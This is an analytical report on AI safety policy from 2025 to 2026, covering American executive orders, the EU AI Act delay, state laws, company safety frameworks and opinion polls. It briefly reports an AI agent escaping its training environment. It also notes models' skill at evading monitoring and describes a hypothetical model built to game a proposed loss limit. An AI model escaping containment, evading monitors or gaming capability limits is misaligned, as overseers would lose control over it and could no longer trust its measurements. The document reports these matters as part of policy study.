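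The change of president in January 2025 explains the revocation of Biden's order, the new aim in Order 14179 and most of what followed that year, but it does not explain the changes in 2026. The same president, with the same party in control of Congress, went from removing oversight to considering compulsory approval, then to 90 days of voluntary access, then to no order, and then to 30 days of voluntary access. The last four positions came within about a month.

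Tsebelis expects this instability where one person decides alone. Trump's preference appears to have shifted with the latest event and adviser. Mythos strengthened the people who wanted restrictions, and the companies' complaints about delay strengthened those who did not. Biden's order faced one large risk of reversal, when he left office, while policy under Trump has faced smaller risks every few weeks.

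Elections still mattered in 2026 because politicians anticipated them. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI companies were already "bracing for a Democrat-controlled Congress" before the vote. A voluntary accord signed in September may have been partly an attempt by the companies and the president to show that a law was unnecessary.

Democrats then won both chambers, and from 3 January 2027 they will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, pointing out that no federal law governs how companies build, test or release the most powerful systems. She wants legislation that would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them, submit to third-party audits, and stop silencing whistleblowers. Federal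 and state regulators would enforce and update the requirements.

Her list and the accord both include outside audits. Six companies and a Republican president have now said in writing that such audits are critical, so it would be awkward for them to argue that a law requiring audits is unreasonable. They will probably still object to the regulators, the penalties and the role of the states.

The midterms did not give Democrats the power to pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them, so an AI bill needs either his signature or the votes of many Republicans. Democrats could attach audit requirements to a defence or spending bill that he wants to sign, or hold hearings on whether the companies met their deadlines.

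## AI rules in Europe, Britain and the American states

A president could revoke Biden's AI order alone because Congress had never written the order's requirements into law. The European Union and several American states did pass AI statutes, which are harder to undo. Even so, in 2026 the EU postponed the most demanding part of its AI Act, and Colorado replaced its AI law before anyone had to comply with it. California's law on the most powerful models, which is weaker than the bill its governor had vetoed a year earlier, took effect on schedule.

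### The AI Act and the Draghi report

The EU's AI Act, signed on 13 June 2024, regulates AI mainly by how it is used. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, if the provider manages the risks, keeps records and makes human oversight possible. A separate chapter covers companies that build general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46. Its duties were to start in stages between February 2025 and August 2027.

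Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published his report on European competitiveness in September 2024, 39 days after the AI Act came into force and before any of its duties applied. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators, and argued that they made it hard for young companies to grow. Much of the report was about expensive energy and low investment, but national leaders soon took up his argument about regulation. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the later changes to their response, which included a call in November 2024 for a "simplification revolution".

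The first proposal to be dropped was the AI liability directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022 to accompany the AI Act. It would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it foresaw no agreement. The directive had never become law, so withdrawing it removed no existing legal duty. The EU had also updated its general product liability law in 2024 to cover software, which achieves part of the same aim.

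The Commission defended the AI Act itself for longer. In early July 2025 more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. In September Draghi called for a pause on the next rules for high-risk systems. On 19 November, four and a half months after ruling out a pause, the Commission proposed one in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

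### What the digital omnibus changed

The proposal belonged to the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. Legislators separated the AI part and rushed it through. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

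The whole process took 250 days, whereas the EU needed almost two and a half years to get from a proposal to a deal on gene-edited plants. The deadline probably explains the difference. Veto points usually protect an existing rule because doing nothing leaves it in place. Here, if the EU had done nothing, duties would have taken effect while companies lacked the technical standards for them and some countries lacked a regulator.

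| Duty | Original start | Start under the 2026 text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices | February 2025 | Same | Applies |
| Training staff to understand AI | February 2025 | Same | Applies in a weaker form |
| Documentation for general-purpose models, and risk assessment for the most powerful | August 2025 | Same | Applies, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Same | Applies |
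| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Applies after a four-month delay |
| Bans on AI-made child abuse material and sexual images of people who have not consented | None | 2 December 2026 | New, and applies |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Delayed 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Delayed 12 months |

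The EU also cut back some of the AI Act's requirements. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so fewer products will count as high-risk, and extended lighter paperwork to mid-sized firms. The Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the law, is nearly right in saying that "nothing already in force was rolled back". The exception is the staff training duty, which had applied since February 2025. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

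Critics of the Act were disappointed too. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and complains that the EU gained time without fixing overregulation. The law firm White & Case similarly tells businesses in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the extension does not materially reduce the work they must do.

#### Whether the delay is a reversal

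The EU has delayed the high-risk duties but not reversed them, since they remain in the law with fixed dates. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once it judged the standards ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, which companies can plan around and outsiders can check.

But the delay will exempt some systems for much longer than 16 months. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a company that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. The exemption will matter less for products that companies redesign often, which include most AI software.

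The reason for the delay could also recur. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, records that the Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. If most of the others are still unpublished in late 2027, companies will have the same argument for another postponement. A second delay would greatly strengthen the case that the EU had reversed these duties in substance.

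Late standards and worry about competitiveness both contributed to the delay. The regulation stresses the standards, while the Council's announcement presents the change as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Missing standards would probably have justified some delay even without Draghi's report. They don't explain the relief for mid-sized firms or the weaker training duty, which fit the competitiveness agenda better. In the earlier inequality, the missing standards raised C, the cost of complying, and Draghi's report raised G, the ground that leaders thought Europe was losing.

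The EU did not change the duties on general-purpose models, although these come closest to addressing what AI safety researchers worry about. Companies that build the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The omnibus also gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

### Britain and the summits

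Britain never passed a comparable statute. Its main contributions were a declaration and a testing body, both from November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, agreeing that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It called for governments to keep working together on these risks but imposed no duties, so no government had anything to repeal.

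In February 2025, 468 days after the Bletchley summit, about sixty countries endorsed a statement at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain declined for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The British government complained that the statement contained too little on national security and was vague about global governance. Only the American refusal was clearly a retreat from Bletchley, a difference that a count of signatures would miss.

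Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name probably also suited a government that wanted good relations with Washington. The institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities and studying how humans could lose control of them. It has now served three prime ministers from two parties, which is good evidence that both parties support it.

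Agreement on binding AI rules is less clear. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised such rules for the companies building the most powerful AI models, but the Labour government has not introduced a bill.

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, more than eighty governments, including those of the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration. It focused mostly on spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said there that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States therefore probably resumed signing more because the declaration required so little than because its views had changed.

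On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, a position closer to the one taken at Bletchley. In a letter he quoted, the AI Security Institute wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham also told the MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before.

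The Bletchley signatories were mostly reacting to forecasts, while Burnham could cite evidence of things already happening. But he wants a deal in 2027 through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair that year. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block an agreement or insist on one as mild as New Delhi's.

### California and New York

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required companies training the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

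Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It leaves out the earlier bill's audits and shutdown requirement. Freitas-Groff found that failed bills in Congress often come back in a weaker form, and SB 53 fits that pattern. It still does more for safety than the stricter bill, which never became law.

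New York narrowed its RAISE Act in a similar way. Legislators passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that they rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois legislators then went further than California and New York. In June 2026 they sent their governor a bill that builds on those states' laws and adds an independent audit, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The bill passed almost unanimously, though audits had been one of the more contested parts of California's SB 1047 less than two years earlier.

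### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It required companies to assess the effects of these systems and run programmes to manage the risk. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 after failing to agree on amendments.

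On 14 May 2026, 47 days before Colorado's delayed 2024 AI law was due to take effect, Polis signed a replacement. The new law requires companies to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and to give them certain rights to information and review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that it requires no impact assessments or risk-management programmes. Those were the main duties of the 2024 law, so this is a reversal. It came 727 days after the 2024 law was signed, and no company ever had to comply with that law.

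An election doesn't explain Colorado's repeal, because the governor was the same and Robert Rodriguez, the Democrat who had sponsored the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, connects the repeal with Trump's campaign against state AI laws and with the EU's agreement to delay its Act. The EU agreement can't have mattered much, because negotiators reached it only a week before Polis signed, though the Commission had proposed the delay six months earlier. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to stop the Colorado law and the Justice Department had joined the challenge, but no court had ruled. Polis's doubts and the industry's complaints predated all of this, so Colorado seems to have passed the 2024 law before its leaders had really agreed on it.

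### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress came close to blocking state AI rules in 2025. On 22 May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. On 1 July, 40 days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates senators' support for state regulation, because a compromise had collapsed the night before and the ban's supporters had little reason to defend it once it was certain to fail. Even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it. By November Republicans were trying to revive the idea (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed again.

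Trump then acted on his own, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order depended on judges blocking these laws or on states being scared into abandoning them.

The order's results after a year are modest. By June 2026, according to ABC News, states had introduced more AI bills than the year before, some of them from Republicans, and the White House had given no sign of withholding money. The Justice Department's suit in Colorado challenged a law that the state then replaced. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes two further steps, neither of them a statute. The White House proposed a national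 standard in March, and the Federal Trade Commission argued in a draft statement in July that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The order may still have discouraged some legislators, but New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after it was issued.

A bill in Congress could override state AI rules, which the order could not do. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wants compulsory audits, drafted a law that would have overridden some state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, sixteen days after Democrats won the House, Trahan published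 a version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one.

Whether blocking a state law counts as a reversal depends on what Congress puts in its place. Congress would reverse the audit requirement that Illinois legislators voted for if it blocked the audits and replaced them with nothing. A federal law requiring similar audits might displace the Illinois law while extending its main requirement to the whole country.

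### How quickly each kind of instrument moved

| Policy | Adopted | Main change so far | Days | How far it moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | US and Britain decline the Paris statement, 11 February 2025 | 468 | Nobody revoked it, but the US changed its position |
| UK institute | 2 November 2023 | New name, 14 February 2025 | 470 | Narrower remit, same core work |
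| Colorado's AI Act | 17 May 2024 | Replacement, 14 May 2026 | 727 | Reversed before it applied |
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | Omnibus signed, 8 July 2026 | 755 | High-risk duties delayed, most others kept |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | None by 5 December 2026 | 432 so far | In force |

Biden's order lasted 448 days, and the declaration and the institute changed after almost the same length of time. The three cases are not independent, because all date from the same week in 2023 and faced the same new American administration in early 2025. The statutes went unchanged for about nine months longer, and then one of them was completely undone.

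A statute's start date seems to matter at least as much as its legal form. The EU postponed duties that companies were still preparing for but barely changed those they were already obeying. Colorado's law never took effect. California's took effect three months after Newsom signed it, and legislators elsewhere have copied it. EPA's chemical accident rule resembles Colorado's law, because it lost its main duties before the deadline to comply.

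Some of this may only mean that governments start with the easy duties. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish safety plans that several of them had already written, while Colorado wanted thousands of ordinary employers and landlords to do something new. None of these governments has tried an expensive duty with an early start date, which would be a better test.

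## What AI companies did with their own safety commitments

AI companies made safety promises before any of these laws took effect. The evidence on what happened to those promises comes mainly from comparing dated versions of the documents that contain them. Most remain in some form, but the leading companies have weakened the ones that could have forced them to stop work.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

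Seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

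The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had no obligations under it. The September text compared each new model with the same company's best one. The pledges were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and they remained in place when Trump revoked Biden's order. That is weak evidence of their strength, because breaking them carried no penalty and so nobody needed to cancel them.

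At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously" need to be accompanied by regulation.

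Companies were slow to keep some of these promises. Around the November 2023 Bletchley summit, four developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Politico reporting cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its safety results only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

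### What a score of 53% means

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough audit of the pledges. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers separately looked for proof in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

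The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws came next, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government. The best result, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is largely misleading because half of the companies made no such models and passed automatically.

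A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a pledge, and most of the pledges didn't require any, so these scores do not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. Some companies with a zero for protecting weights barely develop models, while others may keep quiet about their security to avoid helping thieves. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

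An audit of this kind also can't show whether a pledge changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, but it would want to advertise that even without a pledge. Outsiders also can't tell from published documents whether managers overruled a safety team or cut a test short. The September 2026 accord promised outside auditors, who might see more of this if the companies let them. The audit scored the companies only once, so measuring reversal would require scoring them again with the same indicators.

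### Anthropic's promise to pause

Company frameworks are easier to follow over time because companies number and date each version. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, setting out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If the safeguards were not ready, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", a clause quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

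The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since then. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards but loosened the testing requirements. For example, Anthropic raised the longest allowed gap between full tests from three months to six, because frequent tests had left too little time for thorough ones. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

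On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the attacks its next level of security had to withstand, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It activated that level eight days later. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. The argument may be sound, but lowering a standard just before having to meet it looks bad.

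Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the pause commitment on 24 February 2026, 889 days after the first version. It also turned some of the hardest safeguards, such as security against the most capable states' ordinary hacking operations, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) said it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help someone build a weapon, and slower laboratory studies finished after better models were out. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone.

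An executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Critics replied that the promise should have held despite competition. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless.

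That last conclusion goes too far. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also took on new duties, including publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, getting it reviewed by outsiders. But removing the pause reversed the policy's strongest requirement. As with Colorado's AI law, the reversal came before the hardest duties applied, because Anthropic rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

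Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the next 134 days, strengthening it in some places and weakening it in others. In April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, demand outside reviews. In July it began requiring that unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

### OpenAI, Google and the clauses about rivals

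OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it 484 days later, in April 2025. The first version allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Under the second, the criterion is whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and said it would handle it through its rules for users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had quietly dropped a requirement to test specially trained versions of its models.

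Google's principles lasted longer. In June 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, the company listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that broke international norms. It deleted the list 6 years 8 months later, on 4 February 2025. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch responded that voluntary principles were no substitute for binding law. The day it deleted the list, Google also updated its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024 to deal with severe risks from its most powerful models.

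All three companies wrote clauses about what they might do if rivals were less careful. The first clause applied only in emergencies, and later ones covered ordinary competition.

| Document | Date | Situation | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly | May loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments |
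| Anthropic, version 2.0 | October 2024 | A rival nears or passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
| Google, second version | February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt its own protocols |
| OpenAI, second version | April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, but must say so and stay more protective than the rival |
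| Anthropic, version 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all close rivals can show that they contain the risk | Must delay its models if they fall short |

Anthropic now describes its old policy as a promise to reduce risk "without regard to" what other developers did, but a 2024 clause already made an exception to that promise. Version 3.0 of the policy went further and made the duty to delay depend on what rivals did from the start.

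Anthropic has no duty to delay in the case that the theory of races treats as most dangerous, where a careless rival is close behind, although it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. Even when it leads, the duty ends once it no longer believes its lead is significant. The other trigger for delay requires strong evidence about every competitor that has or will soon have a comparable model, so one reckless company could keep it from applying.

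Conditional promises can still do some good, because a company that fears being undercut may accept a strict rule if its rivals do too, and saying so in advance makes an agreement easier to reach. But if two companies each promise to be careful only when the other is, both can be careless without breaking their word. Each company also judges for itself whether the condition holds, with limited knowledge of what its rivals do.

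### Learning or retreat

Companies usually say they revised their commitments because of what they learned, and sometimes that was true. Anthropic, for example, had tried testing every three months and found a problem with it. Google's change is harder to defend that way, because competition for AI leadership does not make weapons or surveillance less harmful.

The end of Anthropic's pause promise is a mixed case. The company had hoped that by the time its models became very dangerous, governments would be coordinating the safeguards it could not manage alone. Their failure to do so was new information about politics and rivals, which raised G in the earlier inequality, but Anthropic did not argue that the danger had shrunk. Its main argument, that a pause by careful companies would let careless ones set the pace, was already available in 2023. Dropping the promise is more fairly called a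 retreat, though Anthropic explained it openly and learned something about testing along the way.

Companies can also act more strictly than their written commitments require. OpenAI said that in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Readers could not learn this by comparing the texts of safety frameworks, and outsiders know about the cost only because OpenAI described it.

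### Changing positions on regulation

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published the same month, called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems. It argued against requiring licences or audits for AI below that level, as AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* noted. The company could therefore later oppose many bills without contradicting itself.

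OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws. That May, two years after proposing licences for powerful AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules.

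By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to slow AI development. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare agreement between major labs. Altman also asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards. Amodei has since proposed a federal law that would set minimum standards and let states go further in most areas. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the law would include audits, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees.

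### The proposal for agreed limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. They presented the limits as a way to preserve human control while continuing to build smarter AI. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. The proposal would replace the clauses that relax a company's commitments when a rival is careless with limits that bind all the companies.

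They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it earlier that month. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text. Its "loss", the logarithm of its perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki expects important new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

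Companies cut text into tokens differently, so their figures for loss per token are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 300. A company that cuts the page into 400 tokens reports 0.75 per token, and one that cuts it into 500 reports 0.60, so only the second seems to have passed the range. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. Measuring loss per character would avoid the problem.

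Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks. The first is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks for rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives his example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score on Anthropic's index of overall ability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it was the weaker model.

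Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. In their example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so stay under the limit. They still think a limit would be better than none. Third, Kaplan expects companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. He would also track finished models' abilities, their skill at evading monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

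These are mostly disagreements about measurement. Both companies say they want common limits, but neither has adopted one. OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits. Amodei's evaluators could check compliance without a law if a company invited them in, but the company could also ask them to leave.

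## Opinion polls: whether views of the risk changed when policy did

American polls mostly show worry about AI holding steady or rising, both before President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and before he moved back towards oversight in June 2026. They therefore give little support to the idea that governments usually loosen safety rules because people have become less afraid of a technology.

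### American worry since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52% by August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and with a margin of error of nearly two points, changes that small don't show a shift in opinion.

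Biden's order of October 2023 therefore followed a real rise in worry, but on this measure worry had not fallen before the order was revoked. The table adds questions that three other organisations asked repeatedly.

| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, after the revocation | 2026, before the June order | 2026, after the June order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% | 51% | 50% | – | 52% |
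| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% | – |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | – | – | 44% | 55% | – |
| Quinnipiac: government is not doing enough to regulate AI | – | – | 69% | 74% | – |
| Annenberg: government has done too little to regulate AI | – | – | – | 65% | 68% |

Gallup's series is the best evidence that opinion softened before policy changed. The share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell nine points between 2023 and 2024, before the revocation. But most of that shift went to the middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that only 9% now think AI does more good than harm.

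Worry rose in two of the series before the June 2026 order. Gallup's figure rose eight points in a year, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows an 11-point increase between April 2025 and March 2026. The Quinnipiac poll predates Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, so the model's hacking capabilities can't have caused that increase.

Jobs are a likelier cause. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between the two Quinnipiac polls. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found a smaller rise on a similar question, from 64% in 2024 to 71%. But the June order dealt with cyberattacks, not jobs. If public opinion influenced the White House, it did so only in a general way, and officials chose a different danger to act on. A simpler explanation is that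 Mythos changed the minds of a few dozen officials, whom pollsters don't survey.

### What the wording does

A question's wording can change a poll's result more than a year of news does. Roser (2026) compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Pew and Gallup offer a middle answer, and only 9% of people in each survey chose the positive one. Quinnipiac offers no middle answer, and 34% said AI would do more good than harm. All five surveys still found more negative than positive views, so that finding is solid, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

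Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can join are sometimes very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

Differences in the wording of poll questions about the pace of AI can look like a change in opinion. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. In July, after the June order, it found 63%. But the May answers add up to 100%, while the July answers leave 11% of people with no opinion. Among those who gave an opinion in July, 71% (63 out of 89) said "too quickly", the same share as in May.

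Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions when that answer is offered. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Pew offered it in February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast and 8% too slowly in an AP-NORC poll in late September. The "too fast" figures are close, but the polls asked different questions, so the results should not be read as a trend. AP-NORC finished interviewing the day before Trump and six companies signed their safety accord, which makes its poll a useful baseline for measuring any effect of the accord.

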